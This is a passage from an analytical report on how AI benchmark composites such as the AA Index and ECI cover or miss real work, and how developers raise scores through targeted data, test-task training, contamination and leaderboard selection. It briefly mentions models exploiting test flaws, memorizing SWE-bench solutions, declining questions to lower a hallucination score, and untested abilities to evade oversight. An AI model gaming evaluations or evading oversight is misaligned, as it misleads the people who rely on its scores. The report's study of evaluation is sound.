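AA-Briefcase comes closest to testing work that experts disagree about. But the statistical method behind its Elo ratings treats disagreement between judges as error. That is reasonable if one judge overlooked something, but less so if two good analysts would have advised the client differently.

### How much human work the tests cover

Several recent studies measure coverage by comparing benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations and the activities they involve. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. Many tasks within a benchmark are nearly alike, so the researchers sampled only until new tasks added little variety. They had a language model match each of the 10,288 sampled tasks to fields and skills. In a check of 90 tasks, the model's agreement with human annotators was about 90%.

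The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had few tasks even though people do most of the work on computers:

| Field | Share of the field's work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The tests concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each occupation by how important the skill is to it. O\*NET divides work into 41 activities, so the average share is about 2.4%, and both skills are ordinary parts of working life. They take up too much of the testing, while interaction with other people, which most jobs require, gets very little.

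Hudson sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 activities and found at least one benchmark for 24 of them. More than 300 of the benchmarks involved processing information. The 17 activities with no benchmark were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, negotiating and hiring staff. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found at least one task for 85% of the activities, or about 35.

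The two counts differ partly because Wang and colleagues included benchmarks for social situations and physical work. They also matched individual tasks, while Hudson matched whole benchmarks. Under their method, a single negotiation exercise among thousands of coding problems is enough for negotiation to count as covered. The share of tasks that test a skill is therefore more informative than whether the skill appears.

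A benchmark can also miss most of the activities within one occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 on questions related to economists' work, but those questions covered only two of ten relevant activities. For training and development managers, the score was 0.90 and the questions covered two of eight activities, so neither score means that AI can do about 90% of the job.

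Evaluators want more than broad coverage. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, GDPval covered the most activities, though it has only 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis included its own version of GDPval in the AA Index until version 4.3.2 and removed it in version 5.0, but still publishes the results separately. AA-Briefcase, now the largest knowledge-work component, has 91 tasks in four scenarios. It represents a long project more realistically but samples fewer kinds of work.

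Weighting can make an index more relevant to a particular job. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company's indices for single fields weight each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. A law firm should find the legal index more useful than the general one. But if no component tests how well a model negotiates a settlement, changing the weights won't make the index measure that skill.

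Not every index should match the labor market. Wang and colleagues note that software can speed up work in many other fields, which is a good reason to test coding more than its share of employment. Some skills matter because of the harm they could cause, even if few people use them at work.

### Missing tests of dangerous capabilities

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when they assess severe risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, using a language model to classify each question. They found none that tested whether a model could:

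- evade human oversight
- copy or improve itself
- carry out AI research and development on its own

Only five questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. More than 100,000 concerned the tendency to make things up.

The survey was narrower than its size makes it look, because 89% of the questions came from MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias. MMLU's test has about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 attributed to it are probably training material distributed with it. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety. The classification was also generous in places. An ordinary factual question could count as a test of hallucination because a model might answer it wrongly, and a geometry problem described in words could count as a test of handling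 images.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in the AA Index, includes tasks in computer security and model training. The ECI list includes two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, as well as PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can carry out post-training. But neither composite appears to have a component that tests self-replication or evading oversight. Researchers can test for such capabilities separately, and a regulator would need those results because the composites give no direct evidence of whether a model has them.

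### Passing the tests and doing the job

A component may test only the part of a skill that software can check. METR, the group that estimates time horizons, studied this in programming in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to use. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that had passed.

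In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers of open-source projects, who normally decide which code changes to merge. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They decided whether they would merge each one without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

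The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, which shows that their standards vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% received an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

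METR doesn't interpret this as a fixed limit on the models. Each model had a single attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions would probably have solved many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better. The gap seemed to widen over time, but this trend was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that led the field at release.

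METR writes that benchmarks are "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not." When a task is well specified, a test can confirm that a model produced what the instructions required. Messier tasks leave more to judgment, and success may depend on what several people want. Programming involves both, since software can check whether a function returns the right number more easily than whether the next programmer will understand the code.

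Reinforcement learning may widen the difference, since it works best where a grader can reliably score each attempt. METR suggests that much depends on whether language models can score messy work reliably. If they can, developers can train for documentation and readability much as they train for correct output. Otherwise, models may keep improving faster on the kind of task that benchmarks favor.

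The AA Index now partly addresses METR's criticism by including FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition built with open-source maintainers to test whether a code change is good enough to merge. It combines hidden tests with a list of quality criteria. A language model judges whether a change meets the criteria, so the score only approximates a maintainer's decision. But the benchmark shows that designers can fill a gap once they find an affordable way to grade the work.

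### Whether a test measures the skill it names

A skill can appear on the list of components and still go largely untested. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score supports claims about the skill it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test that mostly rewards memory, for example, has low construct validity.

Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in almost all the benchmarks they reviewed. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover most of the tests in today's composites.

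The source of the questions can also limit what a score measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it calculates with larger numbers.

One way to check construct validity is to compare how tests rank models. Two tests of the same skill should produce similar rankings, and tests of different skills should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) made this comparison for 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. Capability tests with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as tests with the same label. Safety tests often agreed only weakly, even when they were meant to measure the same thing.

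The accuracy score from BBQ is supposed to measure bias, but its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result companies report for new models. A table that includes it may appear to cover bias while mostly repeating what the reasoning tests already measure.

Low agreement between tests doesn't prove that a test is bad, because two researchers can reasonably mean different things by "bias." Capability tests that agree closely may still measure distinct skills that developers have improved together. In either case, a component's name is weak evidence of what it adds to an index.

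### Starting from a list of abilities

Evaluators could avoid some of these gaps by listing the abilities they care about before looking for tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from test results. It covers ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, each weighted at 10%. A system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

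Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% across ten equally weighted areas. GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories, so it averaged about 63% in the other nine. That zero could lower the total by no more than 10 points, although a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold almost any job. The total includes this weakness, but a reader has to look at the separate scores to see it.

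According to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, the two models lost many points in seven of the areas, including hearing and long-term memory storage, which overlap with gaps in the AA Index. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so 57% is no longer a good estimate of current AI ability. The EBR-bench results suggest that learning from experience was still a weakness in July 2026, but they predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

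A list of abilities taken from human psychology may leave out those that nearly everyone has, just as factor analysis misses skills that all models share. For example, most adults can remember the purpose of their job from month to month, but few intelligence tests check this.

### Predicting an untested skill

Someone who needs a skill that no component tests can only estimate it. If the aim is to choose between two models, the estimate depends on how far apart they are on the index and how strongly the index correlates with the skill. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-ranked model is also better at the untested skill is

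Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

Here r is the correlation and d is the gap between the models on the index, in standard deviations. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. The expected difference in the untested skill is rd, and the square root measures how much the actual difference varies around it.

| Gap on the index | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
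| 0.2 standard deviations | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 standard deviation | 93% | 70% | 59% |
| 2 standard deviations | over 99% | 86% | 67% |

If the correlation is high, a big lead is good evidence, but a small lead like those that usually separate the top few models is still not much better than chance.

Nobody knows how strongly an untested skill correlates with benchmark scores, because calculating the correlation requires scores on that skill. The high correlations between benchmarks come from skills that designers found practical to test. Using them to predict how well a model negotiates assumes that negotiation is about as closely related to those skills as they are to each other.

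That assumption is safest when the new task is similar to the tested ones. Zhu could predict most of the variation on a hidden benchmark from the average of the others, but all the benchmarks had results that Artificial Analysis could grade. A company that wants to automate spreadsheets can reasonably expect a high-scoring model to do well, especially if software can check the results. Desai and colleagues found that different capability tests agree closely, which also supports this expectation.

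The index is a much poorer guide when a model lacks something the task requires, such as the ability to hear or to keep memories between sessions, because a higher physics score doesn't make up for that. The same is true when the question is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Safety tests agree only weakly with each other, so there is little reason to think that a general score would predict such behavior.

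Long jobs are another problem, because one weak step can make the whole job fail. Suppose a model succeeds 98% of the time at each of nine tested steps in a ten-step job, but only 50% of the time at the untested one. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole job about 42% of the time. Even an index that predicted the nine tested steps perfectly would be badly misleading about the whole job.

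Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. The best of ten models at learning a new job over several weeks may still be much worse at it than an average employee.

A model can also be better at an untested skill than its index score suggests, as Claude Fable 5.1 is at predicting protein sequences. Buyers could underestimate models too, because many tests forbid the help that people would normally give. In AA-Briefcase, for example, a model can't ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback. Some models may be much more useful in an office where they can do both.

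Overestimating an untested skill has different consequences from underestimating one. A company that overestimates a model's ability to deal with customers can discover the mistake in a small trial. A regulator that underestimates a dangerous skill because the model's index score is modest may first learn of it from an actual attack.

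## Training models toward the tests in an index

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to raise it. AI developers have good reasons to try to raise a composite score, since buyers and reporters use it to compare models. Only the component tests count toward the score, so developers have an incentive to favor the skills those tests cover.

### Where the effort goes

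A developer who wanted to raise its AA Index score as cheaply as possible would work on whatever has the highest value of

weight × expected gain / cost

Suppose a developer expects each of three projects to raise a model's score in one skill by 20 points. The weights below are real, but the costs are invented.

| Project | Weight | Cost | Index points gained | Index points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
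| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | $6 million | 3 | 0.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiation | 0% | $1 million | 0 | 0 |

A developer trying to raise the index would start with GDP.pdf, despite its low weight, because progress on it takes little effort. The index doesn't test negotiation, so work on that skill would raise the score only if it also helped with the tested tasks.

Developers all care about more than an index. Customers might pay for a model that negotiates well, and a company that ignored them would lose business however high it ranked. But an index score appears soon after a release, while customers may need months to find out how well a model does their work.

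### Points for answering nothing

The scoring rules of a component can also create shortcuts. A model that declines every question in AA-Omniscience still collects 5 index points for avoiding hallucination. This follows from how Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate:

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. If a model declines all 3,000 questions, the rate is 0 / 3,000 = 0.

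GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting would have earned less than 5 points. On the first version of the test, it had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. At today's weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination, those results would be worth 3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85 points.

A developer could gain more by training a model to decline questions selectively. Suppose a model answers 1,200 questions correctly and declines the other 1,800. One more correct answer would add 10 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0033 index points, and a wrong one would subtract 5 / 1,800 ≈ 0.0028. Attempting another question therefore raises the expected index score if the model has more than about a 45% chance of being right.

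Training a model to follow that rule could raise its index score without teaching it any new facts. Users would probably benefit too, because they would see fewer confident mistakes. Jackson and colleagues point out that most benchmarks instead encourage developers to train models that guess, because they don't penalize wrong guesses. None of the 36 models in the study came close to declining every question, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

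### Choosing the pretraining data

Developers start making choices that favor certain tests during pretraining, when they decide which text to use. They commonly try several ways of filtering web pages and keep the one that produces the best benchmark scores. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, studied what happens when developers pursue that goal openly. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, has three steps:

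1. Collect more than 14,000 practice examples from ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, and a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. For each example, rank the documents by how similar they are to it. Each document keeps the best rank that any example gave it.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognize the top 10% of documents, run it on the whole collection, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

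The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare this method with others. Models trained on text chosen to match the ten benchmarks needed only 35% to 55% of the computing power to reach the same scores on them as models trained on text selected by the best existing filters. The researchers also trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 39 other benchmarks.

| How they chose the text | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
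|---|---|---|
| To match the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With an existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained to target the ten benchmarks scored on average 1.7 points higher on them than the model trained with the existing filter, but 2.1 points lower on the other 39. An index of the ten would rank the targeted model first, while an equally weighted index of all 49 would put it 1.3 points behind the model trained with the existing filter. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. The comparison may understate the effect, because the creators of the existing filter also chose it partly by checking benchmark results.

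The models improved because they were trained on more text that matched the tests' subjects and style, not because answers leaked. In smaller training runs, the average score was 62.3 when the researchers matched text to practice examples and 62.4 when they used the actual test questions.

Targeting a single benchmark produced much more lopsided models. Training on text that resembled PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, produced the best PIQA score, 82.6%, but an MMLU score of only 27.0%, barely better than guessing. Training on text that resembled MMLU raised the MMLU score to 53.0%.

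Developers can also adjust the mixture, the proportions of code, mathematics, web pages and other sources in the training data. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes an automated method that tries many random mixtures. For each mixture, it merges models trained on different sources into a stand-in model, which takes little compute. It scores each stand-in by its average rank on tests of language, mathematics and code, then uses the scores to predict which untried mixtures would do better.

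Such searches can take very little computing time. *FastMix* (2026) reports that its method needed only 1.3 hours on a graphics processor to find a mixture. The resulting model averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 47.5 and 47.2 for two rival methods. *FastMix* used the average to compare methods, as is normal in the field, but a developer could just as easily search for the mixture that maximizes the AA Index, using its published weights.

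A data mixture chosen to raise scores on some tests can also raise scores on others. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, says that its automated mixture search also raised scores on tests the search had not used, though scores on several common-sense tests fell slightly.

### Practicing the test task

A developer can also give a model practice at the kind of task a benchmark contains, such as answering multiple-choice questions, without using any of its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted this formula to the scores:

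A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy rises with computing power only above the threshold c, at a rate set by α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

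The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterward, the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant on either test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of some tests. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which of four answers a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. They did much better than older models when the researchers instead listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. On MMLU itself, the newer models' advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

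Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, doesn't easily explain these results. Memorizing MMLU's questions shouldn't improve a model's score on ARC when the options appear in a list. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests in general. Contamination breaks the rules of testing and is usually accidental, whereas developers often include practice material on purpose, and reasonably so. Searching the training data for copied questions won't reveal this material.

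Differences in how much models have been trained for a test can greatly change their ranking. After equal training, models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Equal training also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power. Measured as an area on a chart, that progress shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

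The evidence is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test, so older models may have caught up partly by getting better at mathematics. The models are also old now, and all had public weights. Outsiders usually can't retrain Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't adjust the leading models' scores in the same way.

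### Training tasks modeled on benchmarks

Developers now do much of this training through reinforcement learning, which requires environments (simulated workplaces where a model can act) and tasks with automatic graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe one common kind of task in which a model is given a software project with a bug and graded on whether its repair passes the project's tests, much as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect, which pays people to build environments, has asked for some based directly on prominent benchmarks.

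The same software can serve as both a benchmark and a training environment. One employee of a startup that sells environments told Barber and Denain that customers request environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Sellers don't always know how customers use them.

Several interviewees priced a task at $200 to $2,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 on computing power per task. At those rates, a thousand tasks that imitate a benchmark would cost roughly $2.6 million to $4.4 million, which a leading developer can afford. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

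The interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as updating customer records in Salesforce or filing expense reports. AutomationBench-AA tests similar work in simulated versions of Salesforce, Slack and Gmail. This overlap doesn't prove that anyone is training for the test, because businesses would also pay for a model that does such work well.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, thinks benchmarks influence which environments developers build. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that teams want good results on release day and "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to. He compared today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He said a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career,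 because the first has learned more about the contest than about the profession. Sutskever offered this as a possible reason why models score so well on tests and then make basic mistakes in use, but he described no particular case.

Careful developers check that their training tasks don't copy test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. The paper compares them with 3,251 tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including AutomationBench and earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, to look for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find reused questions, but a model may still get extensive practice at the type of work the benchmark tests.

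### Leaked questions and SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the clearest form of improper training, though it often happens by accident. People post benchmark questions and solutions online, and developers collect them along with everything else. Many developers therefore search their data for overlaps with the tests. The Tülu 3 team, which released an open collection of post-training data and methods, left out any dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of their test suite, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026). But a search for matching strings of words misses rephrased questions. Mizrahi and colleagues didn't attempt such a search on a collection with 1.9 trillion tokens of text rewritten by language models.

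SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can make a widely used benchmark unreliable. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to change the code to pass tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

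OpenAI's first reason was that many of the tests were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required details of one particular solution, such as the name of a function, and rejected other correct solutions.
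- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- **Other faults** affected 5.1%.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models already had little room to improve.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting with that name.

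OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the benchmark. It doesn't show how many points each model gained from this, since a model may have memorized a solution that it could also have worked out.

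The two faults are worse together because when a test requires a detail that nobody could guess, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass while a more capable model fails. The last few points on the benchmark may therefore measure memorization more than programming skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks were too easy rather than too hard, so an 80% score doesn't by itself prove that models had memorized answers.

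The AA Index has some protection against leaks. Artificial Analysis uses private tasks for AutomationBench-AA and keeps its list of 40 CritPt problems private. It also removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience, and gives no credit for a FrontierCode attempt if its software detects that the model looked up the solution. But GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 40% of the index, have published task sets. Even when questions are private, developers can still train models on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, for example, and developers can study its format and write similar projects.

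### Whether the gains are real

Tuning a model toward a benchmark can be a good way to improve it if the test closely resembles the work people need done. A model that learns to update customer records for AutomationBench-AA without damaging them will probably also do this better in a real company. FrontierCode rewards code that maintainers would accept, and developers who train models for that may fix some of the problems METR found in code that passed automatic tests.

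Tuning a model toward the tests in an index misleads buyers when the gains don't extend beyond those tests. Suppose model A rises from 50 to 60 on a benchmark and improves just as much at the corresponding work, while model B also reaches 60 but improves only at handling the benchmark's format. B's developer may have done nothing improper, but a buyer who sees only the two scores can't tell which model got better at the work.

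Results on other tests of the same skill are the most direct evidence of whether a gain is general. If a model trained on bug fixes also gets better at fixing bugs from unfamiliar projects, in another format, it has probably learned something general. If its other skills get worse, the gain can still be real, but the index overstates the overall improvement. The model that Mizrahi and colleagues tuned for ten benchmarks did better on those ten but worse, on average, on 39 others.

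Giving models equal practice helps to separate a lasting advantage from familiarity with a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared, on mathematics tests, a base model that had no fine-tuning for reasoning with fine-tuned versions of it. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher. Wang and Heckel then gave every model two rounds of practice. The first round used one problem with its answer. In the second, each model worked on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and training rewarded whichever answer it gave most often.

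After this practice, the gap almost disappeared. The models had practiced on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure using half of the questions for practice and the other half for testing. The scores on both halves were nearly the same, which suggests that the models hadn't simply adapted to particular questions. One group of fine-tuned models, which had learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead even after equal practice, apparently because they had gained something that brief practice couldn't provide.

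Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity rather than better reasoning. Their conclusion is persuasive about what the base model could do, but a user who can't retrain it still gets better answers from the fine-tuned version. The unadjusted score is therefore more relevant to someone choosing a finished product for work that resembles the test, while the score after equal practice is more relevant to someone who plans to train the model further or wants to know whether a new training method improves reasoning.

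Lack of practice can also make a good model score poorly. Wang and Heckel found that base models at first did poorly on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. An index can therefore underestimate a model whose developer paid little attention to the tests in the index.

### Is a broad mix harder to tune for?

A broad index takes more work to tune for than a single benchmark, because a developer needs data and environments for every component. The tuning is also more likely to be useful elsewhere, since tuning for enough different tests is much the same work as building a generally capable model. When Mizrahi and colleagues chose pretraining text to match benchmarks outside their main ten, matching up to five of them barely changed the results on the ten, but adding more steadily improved them. With all 39, the average on the ten was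 60.9, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered text.

But an index needs a lot of variety to get this benefit. The ten main benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but tuning for them still lowered results on the others. Several components of the AA Index involve similar work with code or a command line.

Kearns argues that many separate measurements of a skill should give a good estimate even if individual benchmarks have faults such as contamination. This holds when the faults are unrelated. Suppose nine equally weighted scores are each wrong by about 6 points, some too high and some too low. The errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 6 / √9 = 2 points. If a developer tunes for all nine tests and inflates each score by 6 points, the average is also 6 points too high, the same error as on a single test.

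Tuning for just one component can also change which model comes first. A model that gains 20 points on a component weighted at 10% gains 2 points on the AA Index, twice the gap between the top two models in July 2026. A lead of 15 points would be much harder to produce this way.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for certain benchmarks and that the ECI then overestimates their models. The size of the error depends partly on how many benchmark results a model has. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a model should score 50% on each, and its developer inflates one score to 70%. With the original fitting method, the model's ECI would be about 1.6 points too high if it had five results and about 0.4 points too high if it had 20. New models often have few results at first, so their early ECI scores are the easiest to inflate.

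## Raising the score through what is submitted and how it is run

A developer can raise a model's published scores without improving the model that customers get. The developer can test many versions and publish the best result, leave out benchmarks where the model did badly, or run the tests with settings and software that suit the model. Scores can also rise without the developer intending it, when a model exploits a flaw in the test.

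### Picking the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard (formerly LMArena), converts the votes into ratings that work much like Elo.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested unreleased versions of their models privately and could publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year, and academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

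Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises the rating even if all of them are equally good. Each rating depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions are rated too high by chance. Suppose these chance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one version has only a 2.3% chance of being rated 20 or more points too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 is rated that far too high is about 46%. The table shows how far above the true value the highest rating should be on average.

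| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the highest rating (standard deviations) | Expected excess if the noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so versions, so cutting the number from 27 to 10 would reduce the excess by only about a quarter. Quadrupling the votes for each version would halve the noise, and therefore the excess.

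Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

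In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any developer may test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap between the copies is probably just luck. But a developer that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from that luck, so the overlap doesn't answer the objection.

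LMArena is more convincing about the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table if the noise is about 5 points. With the same noise, testing 27 versions would add about 10 points. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are harder to use, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily.

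LMArena also says that the gain disappears as new users vote. How quickly this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, a version with 2,000 votes from before its release keeps half of its undeserved gain after 2,000 new votes, and a tenth after 18,000. In its reply, LMArena planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

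New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. Suppose the versions also differ in how much Arena's users really like them, with a standard deviation of τ, while the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The best of 27 should then receive a rating about 2√(σ² + τ²) above the average version. The share of that lead that is real is

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

If σ and τ are both 10 points, the chosen version appears 28 points better than average but is really 14 points better at pleasing Arena's users. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. But the version Arena's users prefer may not be the best for other work.

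### When the tested model isn't the released one

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranking confused users, who didn't find the model that good. Meta appears to have submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released to the public.

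LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. More votes on the customized version would only have produced a more precise rating of a model that the public didn't have.

Arena's stricter rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now require a developer that wants a public score before the full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still test several versions privately. Arena marks the released version's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

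Neither the AA Index nor the ECI includes Chatbot Arena, but a developer can choose between versions of a model using any benchmark it can run itself. As Singh and colleagues point out, developers often finish training with several candidates, each better at different tasks. If a developer releases the candidate that scored highest on the AA Index in its own runs, and Artificial Analysis then tests that model afresh, the part of the score due to luck should disappear. The model's strengths will still be skewed toward the skills the index tests, much as if the developer had trained it for them.

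### Publishing only the good results

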